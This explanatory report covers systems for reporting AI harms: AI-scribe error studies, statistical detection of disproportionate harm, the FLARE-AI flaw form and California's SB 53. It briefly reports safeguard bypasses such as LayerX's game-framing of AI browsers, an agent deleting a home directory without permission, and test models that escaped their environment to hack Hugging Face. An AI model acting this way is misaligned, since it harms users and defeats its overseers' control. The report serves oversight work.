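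Dai and colleagues, who compared the vaccine and bank complaint systems, propose what they call aggregated individual reporting. People who deal with a particular AI system report specific bad experiences with it. The organisation running the reporting system combines these reports over time to work out how the AI behaves, and decides in advance which findings would make it act. Public incident databases don't meet this definition, and neither do schemes for researchers to report flaws, which mostly deal with each flaw separately. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that does.

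The AI's maker, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider can run such a system. A hospital can press the vendor for changes and tell its doctors when not to rely on the tool, though it can't retrain a product it has bought. Outsiders have had mixed results. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which pools pay data from rideshare drivers, produced statistics that led to legislation. Many outside projects depend on grants and close when the money runs out.

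### What the doctors reported

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, which the doctor is supposed to check. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments on a scribe made by Abridge and used in a large American hospital system. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used it in 50,123 outpatient visits. The app let them type a comment about each note, but they left 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred visits, and 415 physicians left none.

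The researchers used software much like the first stages of Anthropic's Clio to group similar comments. The first attempt left 148 comments ungrouped as "noise", although some clearly described safety problems, and some of the groups consisted of praise or fragments such as "Hi". The researchers then removed 77 comments that were not about safety and ran the software again on the other 390, which produced groups that were easier to tell apart.

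| Group | Comments | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 (18.5%) | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses or treatment plans |
| Sleep medicine | 67 (17.2%) | Missing symptoms, missing phone number for the sleep centre |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 (15.6%) | Misspelled names, wrong pronouns |
| Records of discussions | 59 (15.1%) | Missing details of a talk about surgery or a diagnosis |
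| Misattribution | 37 (9.5%) | Confusion over who said something or who was present |
| Formatting, patient history and treatment plan (three groups) | 94 (24.1%) | Details missing, in the wrong section or never discussed |

These comments range from a missing phone number, which is a nuisance, to a wrong dose, which could injure a patient if the doctor overlooks it. Some doctors also reported that the scribe had recorded conditions the patient did not have.

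A few physicians wrote most of the comments. One left 151, and the researchers think the sleep medicine group exists largely because one specialist commented so often. Limiting each physician to ten comments affected only five people but cut the total from 390 to 101, which implies that those five had written about 339 of the comments, or 87%. Medication errors still made up about a fifth of the remaining comments, so that finding doesn't seem to depend on one prolific doctor.

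The other 415 physicians may have reported nothing because they had no problems, or because they corrected the notes without telling anyone. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, looked for errors directly. They ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some real and some scripted, and had AI models search the 565 resulting notes for mistakes. Two other models then tried to refute each important one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Many of these errors involved allergies or medication, and some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination that could not have happened.

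If Abridge's scribe had made errors at that rate, about 15,700 of the hospital's notes would have contained one. Even if each of the 390 comments was about a different faulty note, doctors would have reported only 2.5% of the faulty notes. The comparison is rough because the products and visits were different, but it shows that a low number of comments is weak evidence of safety.

Comment boxes can also make a product look worse than it is, since people have more reason to write when something goes wrong. Dai, Huang and colleagues separately surveyed 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some physicians complained about invented diagnoses and heavy editing, but some said their scribe reduced typing mistakes and let them pay more attention to the patient. The researchers concluded that the comments show safety problems exist, but not how common they are.

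### What happened to the comments

The scribe study does not report any changes the hospital or Abridge made as a result. Dai and colleagues say the hospital should send its findings to the vendor and give doctors guidance on using the tool. For example, if the comments showed that the scribe made mistakes with drugs taken on a schedule, the hospital could warn doctors to check those instructions. Someone may have dealt with individual comments as they arrived, but the published work covers only how reports were collected and grouped.

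According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), doctors submitted more than 100 comments on another scribe, Hyperscribe, between September and December 2025, and its team linked each one to an investigation record. Some comments led to fixes, such as new instructions to distinguish a patient's past medication orders from current ones. For others, the team asked the doctor for clarification or explained that the tool was working as designed. The team investigated a more worrying problem further, in which one patient's data contaminated another's, because the cause was unclear.

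Hyperscribe's team could change the software, so it had an easier job than a hospital that buys a scribe. But the hospital could keep the same kind of record, with added columns for what it asked the vendor to do and when the vendor replied. That would show whether doctors' comments were leading to action.

### Finding a group that is harmed more than others

Grouping comments by subject shows what goes wrong, but a fault may affect some people much more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this from reports. The analyst needs each group's reference share, which is its share of everyone who uses the system. A hospital could take this from its visit records. The analyst then checks whether the group's share of the reports is larger than its reference share.

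Suppose 10% of users send 30% of the reports. Compared with the average user, people in this group report 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3 times as often. Compared with everyone outside the group, they report 3.9 times as often:

(0.30 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.70 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 3.9

This group may report more often because the product harms its members more, because they are more willing to report, or both. The table shows a hypothetical case with 100 reports from 10,000 users, 1,000 of whom belong to the group. In every row, the group sends 30 reports and everyone else sends 70.

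| Explanation | Group: people harmed | Group: share who report it | Others: people harmed | Others: share who report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group suffers more harm | 300 (30%) | 10% | 700 (7.8%) | 10% |
| Harm is equal, but the group reports more readily | 100 (10%) | 30% | 900 (10%) | 7.8% |
| The group suffers less harm, but reports far more readily | 50 (5%) | 60% | 900 (10%) | 7.8% |

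No amount of further reporting would show which row is true. The analyst has to make an assumption about willingness or get evidence from elsewhere. Dai, Gradu and colleagues show how far an assumption can go, using a simple relationship:

over-representation in reports = relative risk of harm × relative number of reports per harm

Both terms on the right compare the group with the average for all users. In the example, the left side is 3. An analyst who is confident that the group sends at most 1.5 times as many reports per harm as the average can conclude that its risk is at least 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 times the average. Willingness to report would explain the whole difference only if the group sent three times as many reports per harm as the average.

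The formal test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the analyst keeps unless the evidence against it is strong: here, that the group's share of reports is no more than β times its share of users. The analyst chooses β to allow for some groups being more willing to report than others. With β = 2, a group that makes up 10% of users could send up to 20% of the reports without raising an alarm.

### Checking after every report

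Reports arrive one at a time, and a hospital would want to know about a problem quickly. But an ordinary statistical test is designed for one look at the data. If an analyst runs a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm on all the reports so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. A sequential test accounts for repeated looks.

One of the tests Dai, Gradu and colleagues use works like a bet against the null hypothesis. Imagine that the analyst starts with a stake of 1. In the example with β = 2, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.875. If the group really sends 20% of the reports, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is:

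0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1

By a theorem called Ville's inequality, if a bet is fair or worse, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every report and raise the alarm at 20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm however long the test runs. If the group sends 30% of the reports, the stake tends to grow. After 100 reports, 30 of them from the group, it is about 17, and it typically passes 20 after roughly 110. The researchers' version also adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

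A hospital would probably watch many groups, each of which could cause a false alarm. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% across 20 groups, the analyst raises the alarm threshold for each group from 20 to 400. In the example, this only roughly doubles the number of reports needed, to about 220, because the stake grows by multiplication.

The researchers tried the method on American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Those dates are impressive, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In 2021 someone would first have had to notice heart inflammation among all the other complaints, as some doctors did.

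They also used real mortgage applications from 2019 to simulate complaints from people the bank had refused. They wanted to find groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. In one simulation, people with weaker finances were more likely to complain, and β was 1.6. A less strict test raised an alarm after 271 complaints on average, but the groups it flagged had a true risk only 5% above average. The betting test needed 1,688 complaints and found groups whose risk was 71% above average. An organisation that wants early alarms must therefore expect to investigate more groups that turn out to be fine.

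The scribe comments would be a difficult case for this method. Some doctors mentioned problems in visits with an interpreter, and the hospital could test whether those visits produced more than their share of comments. But the test assumes that reports are independent, and five physicians apparently wrote 87% of them. If one of the five often worked with interpreters, that person's commenting habits could trigger an alarm. Counting each physician once would avoid this but leave 55 reports. The hospital could get a clearer answer by checking a random sample of notes from visits with and without an interpreter, which would not depend on anyone's willingness to comment.

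### What medicine and aviation add

Older reporting systems have tried to make people more willing to report. In the United States, drug manufacturers must report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar mix for AI, in which developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events and anyone could report the rest. Mandatory reporting makes it harder for a company to withhold what it knows, but it doesn't help with a reaction that no patient or doctor mentioned to the company.

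Confidentiality matters more for people who fear the consequences of reporting. Pilots, mechanics and other aviation staff can report mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than a million reports (Turri and Dzombak, 2022). In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Gabriel Accascina, who has a commercial pilot's licence, describes using it after he strayed into restricted airspace. The controller had told him to remain clear, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction and he thought he was cleared to enter. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, protected his identity, and reporting promptly gave him limited immunity from the aviation regulator. NASA also publishes bulletins to help other pilots learn from such mistakes.

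A doctor may have a similar reason to stay silent, because reporting an error found after signing a note means admitting to having signed something false. If the hospital promised not to use such reports in disciplinary cases, doctors might report more of the errors they missed before signing, which are the ones most likely to reach a patient.

It is less clear that immunity would work for AI companies. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports anything. Immunity is attractive to pilots because they may get caught even if they stay silent. AI companies often hold the only evidence of what their systems did, so a company that expects nobody to find out gains little from immunity. Reporting Gailmard and colleagues' severe events would therefore need to be a legal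 duty, with some way to check that companies comply.

Independent analysts make it harder for a product's maker to explain away a pattern. American health agencies run the vaccine reporting system and accept every report without deciding whether the vaccine was to blame. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* notes that experts then review every serious report and investigate further where necessary. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from NASA's confidential reporting system. By contrast, a 2026 Linux Foundation proposal for sharing AI security incidents would let the participating organisations run the exchange, with governments as observers. Accascina objects that the proposal has no equivalent of NASA.

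### How much still goes unreported

Even these systems miss most adverse drug reactions. Researchers measure how many are missed by searching medical records or following patients closely, then checking which of the reactions they find were in the official database. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed such studies, and later work cites it for the figure that about 94% of reactions go unreported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026) notes that the true extent of under-reporting is unknown and may vary by drug and by the severity of the reaction.

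Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Over six years, only 4% of 674 cases were reported to the national monitoring programme. But staff at one Australian hospital had reported the reactions of about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so much higher reporting rates are possible.

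Reporting rates for the same illness can also differ widely depending on which product people suspect. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2026) found that doctors in the Valencia region of Spain had reported about 28% of cases of this nerve disorder after vaccination. It cites earlier research in which the rate ranged from 12% to 64% between vaccines, and suggests that public alarm about some COVID-19 vaccines made people more likely to report. This 5.3-fold difference in reporting could produce the 3.9-fold gap in the worked example even if there were no difference in harm.

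A rise in reports can mislead in the same way. In the European drug database, much of the increase after 2012 came from patients and relatives reporting non-serious reactions, following a change in the law. An AI company that adds a prominent report button should expect more reports even if the product has become safer.

### Finding harms in social media posts

People also describe bad experiences with AI in public without reporting them to anyone in particular. GPT-4o's flattery went viral this way, but less dramatic problems can be scattered over thousands of posts. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that posts on that large forum about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed the change almost as it happened.

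In October 2026, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published a much broader search in *Move Fast and Mend Things*. They used a version of Google's Gemini to screen 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it identified 575,000 as about harms from AI. Gemini then summarised those posts, drew concepts from the summaries and merged similar ones into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing list of harms, so it could pick up problems that experts had not thought to list.

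One such problem was grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion. About 8,500 posts described it, with peaks within days of OpenAI removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Posts about AI agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026. In one, a user reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away from the computer.

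The count of 575,000 is approximate. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, and agreed with 70% of the acceptances. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts were not about AI harms, although a later stage of sorting was meant to remove some of them. The researchers also report that the filter caught 97% of the real cases, but that figure is for a sample in which the filter had accepted half the posts. Their results imply that the filter should have accepted one of the 50 posts it rejected. If that rate holds for all of the roughly five million posts it rejected, the filter missed about 100,000 real cases and caught closer to 80%.

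The upward trend also needs caution because the researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then looked back over the previous 16 months. Forums that had only recently become worried about AI were therefore more likely to be included, which would make concern seem to grow faster than it did on Reddit as a whole.

A larger bias comes from what people choose to post. Rowe and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the writer, and 45% expressed frustration with a product. Broad social harms, such as the concentration of power, were too rare to get their own category. Like report forms, the posts miss harms that nobody notices, such as an allergy that a scribe left out of a patient's record.

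Reddit posts also have no reference share, because nobody knows how many people used each product or which groups they belonged to. So an analyst can't use the posts to test whether a product harms one group more than another. But a company that reads about a new problem on Reddit could search its own records for it or add a question about it to its report form.

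## FLARE-AI: sending outsiders' reports to the right organisation

People who want a fault in an AI product fixed have to work out who is responsible for it, which can be hard because many apps run on another company's model. The model's developer trains it and builds in some safeguards. The app maker writes the model's instructions, decides how much of each conversation to send it, and may add filters.

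A user of a hypothetical recipe app tells its chatbot that she is allergic to walnuts, and twenty messages later it suggests a walnut pesto. The app maker may have cut off the start of the conversation to save money, so that the model didn't receive the warning. If the model did receive it and suggested the pesto anyway, other apps that run on the same model may have the same fault. The user can't tell from the suggestion which of these happened. She could repeat the conversation in the model developer's own chatbot, and if that chatbot takes the allergy into account, the app is more likely to be at fault. But first she would have to know which model the app uses, and companies often don't say.

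### The 2025 proposal

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal with 34 authors, which has three main parts.

The first is a standard flaw report. It identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names any policy the flaw violates. For bad outputs, the reporter should also say how often they occur. "It forgot my allergy in 6 of 20 attempts" is more useful than "it forgot my allergy", because at that rate a developer who tried the conversation once would have a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate, since the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%.

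The second part is legal protection for good-faith research. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can deter people from looking for flaws. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken the company's rules for good-faith research. Stanford HAI reports that the proposal would also protect researchers from account bans imposed as punishment. A company could still act against someone who used research as an excuse to steal users' data.

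Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it, including model developers, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw only after the companies had had time to fix it. Such a centre would be most useful for flaws that several products share. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) describes how the company LayerX got AI web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity to ignore their safeguards, for example by making the model act as if it were playing a game. LayerX says the affected companies have fixed the problem, so a centre isn't always necessary when a security company finds the flaw, but an ordinary user would have more trouble reaching every company affected.

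### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Some of the same researchers later built a reporting website, FLARE-AI (short for Flaw Reporting for AI). *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compares twelve existing reporting systems, seven of which appear in the table alongside the new one. A vulnerability here is a weakness an attacker could exploit, and a hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to harm.

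| System | Products covered | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
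| CERT/CC, a security coordinator | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a record of attacks on AI | Any | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | All three | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | All three | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that some of these channels existed, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Only three of the twelve systems accept anonymous reports. Most record the model's name but not its version or how the person accessed it, for instance whether they used Claude on Anthropic's website or inside another company's programming tool. Developers said they need both details. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

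OpenAI has since broadened its own channels. SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (2026) reports that in March the company began accepting reports of safety problems that aren't conventional security vulnerabilities. Staff can move a report between the safety and security programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one doesn't have to start again.

### The allergy report, step by step

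FLARE-AI opened as a public demo on 1 July 2026. Its designers had consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form has eight steps and starts with three yes-or-no questions. The recipe app's user would answer no to all of them:

- Has the flaw already caused harm? She noticed the walnuts before she started cooking.
- Could someone with bad intent use it? A forgotten allergy is of little use to an attacker.
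- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic? If she had answered yes, the form would have directed her to the appropriate authorities and stopped, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.

Her first two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Hers is a hazard, so she is not asked about an attacker's methods.

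In the second step she identifies the product and can leave her contact details. If she doesn't know which model the app uses, she can choose "unknown". In the next steps she describes what happened and what kind of harm it could cause. When she selects a broad category of harm, more specific ones appear. She can also explain how to reproduce the fault and attach a screenshot.

She rates the severity for individuals and for society separately. The designers added this distinction after researchers pointed out that a problem like sycophancy may look minor for each person but be serious when it affects millions. A forgotten allergy, by contrast, might kill one person without doing much harm to society.

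In the eighth step she downloads the finished report and chooses who should receive it. The software suggests recipients based on her answers, so if she has named the model, its developer should be on the list. She can choose from dozens of AI developers, security agencies and databases, but the maker of a small recipe app is unlikely to be among them, so she would probably have to email the file to them herself.

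Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread from a model to the products built on it. For now, FLARE-AI is better suited to notifying several developers of a shared flaw than to working out whether a model or an app is at fault.

### What happens after delivery

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that, at launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports only to "a few organizations", which they did not name. These organisations had agreed to receive reports, but not necessarily to answer them or fix anything.

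CERT/CC, which is based at Carnegie Mellon University and has long coordinated the response to software vulnerabilities, has been the most specific about what it will do. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and app makers. They can also publish a notice with a standard identifier, so that everyone who uses the product can learn of the flaw. CERT/CC only coordinates the companies involved, and a model's developer still decides whether to change it.

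There seem to be no published figures on how many reports people have filed through FLARE-AI, how many received a reply, or whether any led to a fix. Before the launch, security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and the designers then changed confusing terms and added missing options. Those trials tested the form, and nobody has yet shown that it gets more flaws fixed.

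FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. This protects the people who file them but makes unanswered reports harder to count. The design does let recipients send status updates. If the project published how many reports each company had received, answered and acted on, outsiders could see which companies were ignoring reports.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would direct NIST to support voluntary reporting. An amended version, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), provides for a national database of AI flaws but does not require developers to respond to reports or fix flaws. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. The project's leaders think it would encourage companies to fix flaws, partly because users could compare the safety of products.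 That might work for well-known chatbots, but few people would check a federal database before using a recipe app. Saxena reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, so the full House had presumably not voted on this one.

### How incident databases differ

The AI Incident Database records harms and near misses from many companies' products, mostly using news reports. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes it as capturing "emerging risks and especially significant issues in AI adoption". The database's editors can add an entry without the company's cooperation, but like most outsiders, they have no power over the product.

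The allergy report would probably never get into such a database, because a cook noticing the walnuts in time wouldn't make the news. FLARE-AI could send it to the model's developer before anyone was hurt. In a more serious case, the reporter could send the same report to both the developer and a database. The developer would have the details it needed, and if the database published an entry, other people could ask what the developer had done about it.

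Companies could also tell each other about their own failures through the exchange outlined in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*. Their accounts could include internal logs that outsiders don't have. However, Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that the proposal offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, so they may leave out the worst cases.

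### The case against a single form

An easy form that accepts everything may attract more reports than anyone can read. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that projects like FLARE-AI have to manage a flood of reports, many of them not serious. Software companies already have this problem. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme. According to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026), machine-generated reports to Apple hid a real flaw in macOS.

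A company that receives more reports can end up finding fewer real flaws, even if more of the reports describe them. Suppose a team can examine 100 reports a week. If it receives 100, of which 20 describe real flaws, it can find all 20. If an easier form brings in 1,000 reports, of which 40 describe real flaws, and the team picks 100 at random, it will find about four.

FLARE-AI is designed to collect structured information so that recipients can sort reports before reading them. This should help with vague reports from people, but an AI system can fill in 30 fields as easily as six. Recipients could also run each report's instructions automatically and start with the reports whose instructions reproduce a fault. They would need a separate queue for reports like Allan Brooks's, because no short test can reproduce three weeks of conversation.

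The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that formal incident reporting should cover only clearly defined events and that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and less serious problems. FLARE-AI is voluntary, so it is largely consistent with this view. The argument would become an objection to FLARE-AI if a law required developers to investigate every report.

Duplicate reports would add to the load. Security researchers warned the designers that people might submit the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts, and suggested using software to compare the meaning of reports. The designers don't list this among the main changes they made. Because FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, it would have to leave most of the matching to recipients. Recipients should merge duplicates but count them, since many independent reports of a fault suggest that it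 is common. If one person sends the same report to ten organisations, it should count only once, and the identifier on each FLARE-AI report should make such copies easy to recognise.

A more serious objection is that reports may reveal dangerous details. Longpre and colleagues accept that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports and by letting the reporter choose who gets them. The designers also plan to give developers the full technical details while incident databases receive only public information. Even so, each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. If one company published a shared flaw before the others had fixed it, the other companies' users would be exposed, so someone has to coordinate the publication date. The 2025 proposal gave that job to the Disclosure Coordination Center. FLARE-AI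 only records the reporter's publication plans, so in practice the job would fall to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

Secrecy is less important for flaws that an attacker can't exploit. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which Transluce discloses to developers in advance, from flaws in a model's behaviour. A chatbot that flatters people does so without any secret technique, and users are safer if they know about it. The recipe app's user could warn other people with allergies on the day she filed her report, without waiting for either company to find the cause.

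## California's SB 53: getting staff warnings to directors and incidents to government

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's AI image generator, Copilot Designer, in his free time. From December 2023, he warned Microsoft that it could produce violent and sexual images, sometimes from harmless prompts. On 6 March 2024, he took his concerns beyond his managers, sending separate letters to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

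Hayden Field of CNBC reported on the letters that day in *Microsoft engineer warns company's AI tool creates violent, sexual images, ignores copyrights* (2024). In one example, Jones typed only "car accident" and got an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. According to Jones, Microsoft acknowledged his concerns but would not withdraw the tool, and it referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model generated the images. When OpenAI did not reply, he published an open letter, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down.

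Microsoft responded that it had robust internal channels for investigating such problems and encouraged staff to use them. In January it had also said that its teams had tested Jones's method of bypassing the safeguards and found that it did not work on Microsoft's products. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion about its own systems. Jones's warning about the method therefore seems to have reached people who could judge it, and they disagreed with him. His complaint about ordinary prompts is harder to dismiss, because Microsoft blocked several of those prompts within days of the CNBC story and so could evidently make part of the change quickly.

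Jones also asked the board for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents. No AI law had required managers to show the directors his earlier warnings. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has imposed a similar duty on the largest AI developers.

### Which companies and staff the law covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

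SB 53's own protections for staff cover only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Summaries of the law can make the protection sound broader. A California State Assembly committee analysis, for example, describes the law as protecting "employees of frontier model developers who report certain risks". A researcher who tests whether a model can help make bioweapons probably qualifies, but an engineer who finds a problem in their spare time, as Jones did, probably doesn't. The definition doesn't mention contractors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

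Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it to report violations of SB 53 itself. A covered employee may also report legal activities that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees who report the same danger are protected only if they also suspect that the company is breaking a law.

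### From an anonymous report to the directors

A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report such dangers, or violations of SB 53, anonymously within the company. Employees need only believe in good faith that their information indicates such a danger or violation. The company must then send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report.

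These rules fix two weaknesses seen in earlier cases. Allan Brooks could not find out whether anyone at OpenAI had taken up his complaint, but an employee who uses this channel should get an update every month. Managers also cannot withhold a warning they think isn't worth the directors' time, because the law requires that the directors receive it.

However, the directors don't have to discuss the warning or decide anything. The statute sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could tell them for a year that it was still looking into the matter. Because delivery is quarterly, a report can wait up to three months to reach the directors, and one that arrives at a random time waits about six weeks on average. By comparison, OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within four days of releasing it. The quarterly rule is a useful check on management, but urgent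 warnings need a faster route.

An anonymous report may also fail to hide who made it. If only three people know that a team skipped a test, a manager can guess who reported it. The employee will often need protection from retaliation as well as anonymity.

### What the company must prove if it fires someone

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish or silence covered employees for making these reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, outside evaluators or foreign governments.

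An employee who sues must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a higher standard than "more likely than not", the usual one in civil cases. If a court thought it 60% likely that the company would have fired the employee anyway for leaking trade secrets, the company would meet the usual standard but probably fail this one.

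The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. An appeal does not suspend the order. Temporary relief matters because a lawsuit can take years, and a safety researcher who has lost access to the company's systems can no longer follow up on the danger.

### When the company must tell the state

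The law's other route leads to the California Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
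- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

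The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It can correct the first report later, so it has no good reason to wait until its investigation is complete.

The emergency office must review developers' reports, but can choose whether to review those from the public. California's public records law doesn't apply to developers' reports, so outsiders will have to rely on an anonymised annual summary, required from January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each failure to report. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and much less for the leading AI companies.

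### A hack that fell below the threshold

The law's first prominent test came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hack triggered none of California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

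The statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks as dangerous conduct, but the list only matters when the conduct could cause a catastrophe. A breach of one company's systems can be alarming without coming near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California could still act afterwards by other means. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards.

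OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal is narrow, but it would add a duty to look for incidents, which the current reporting rule does not include.

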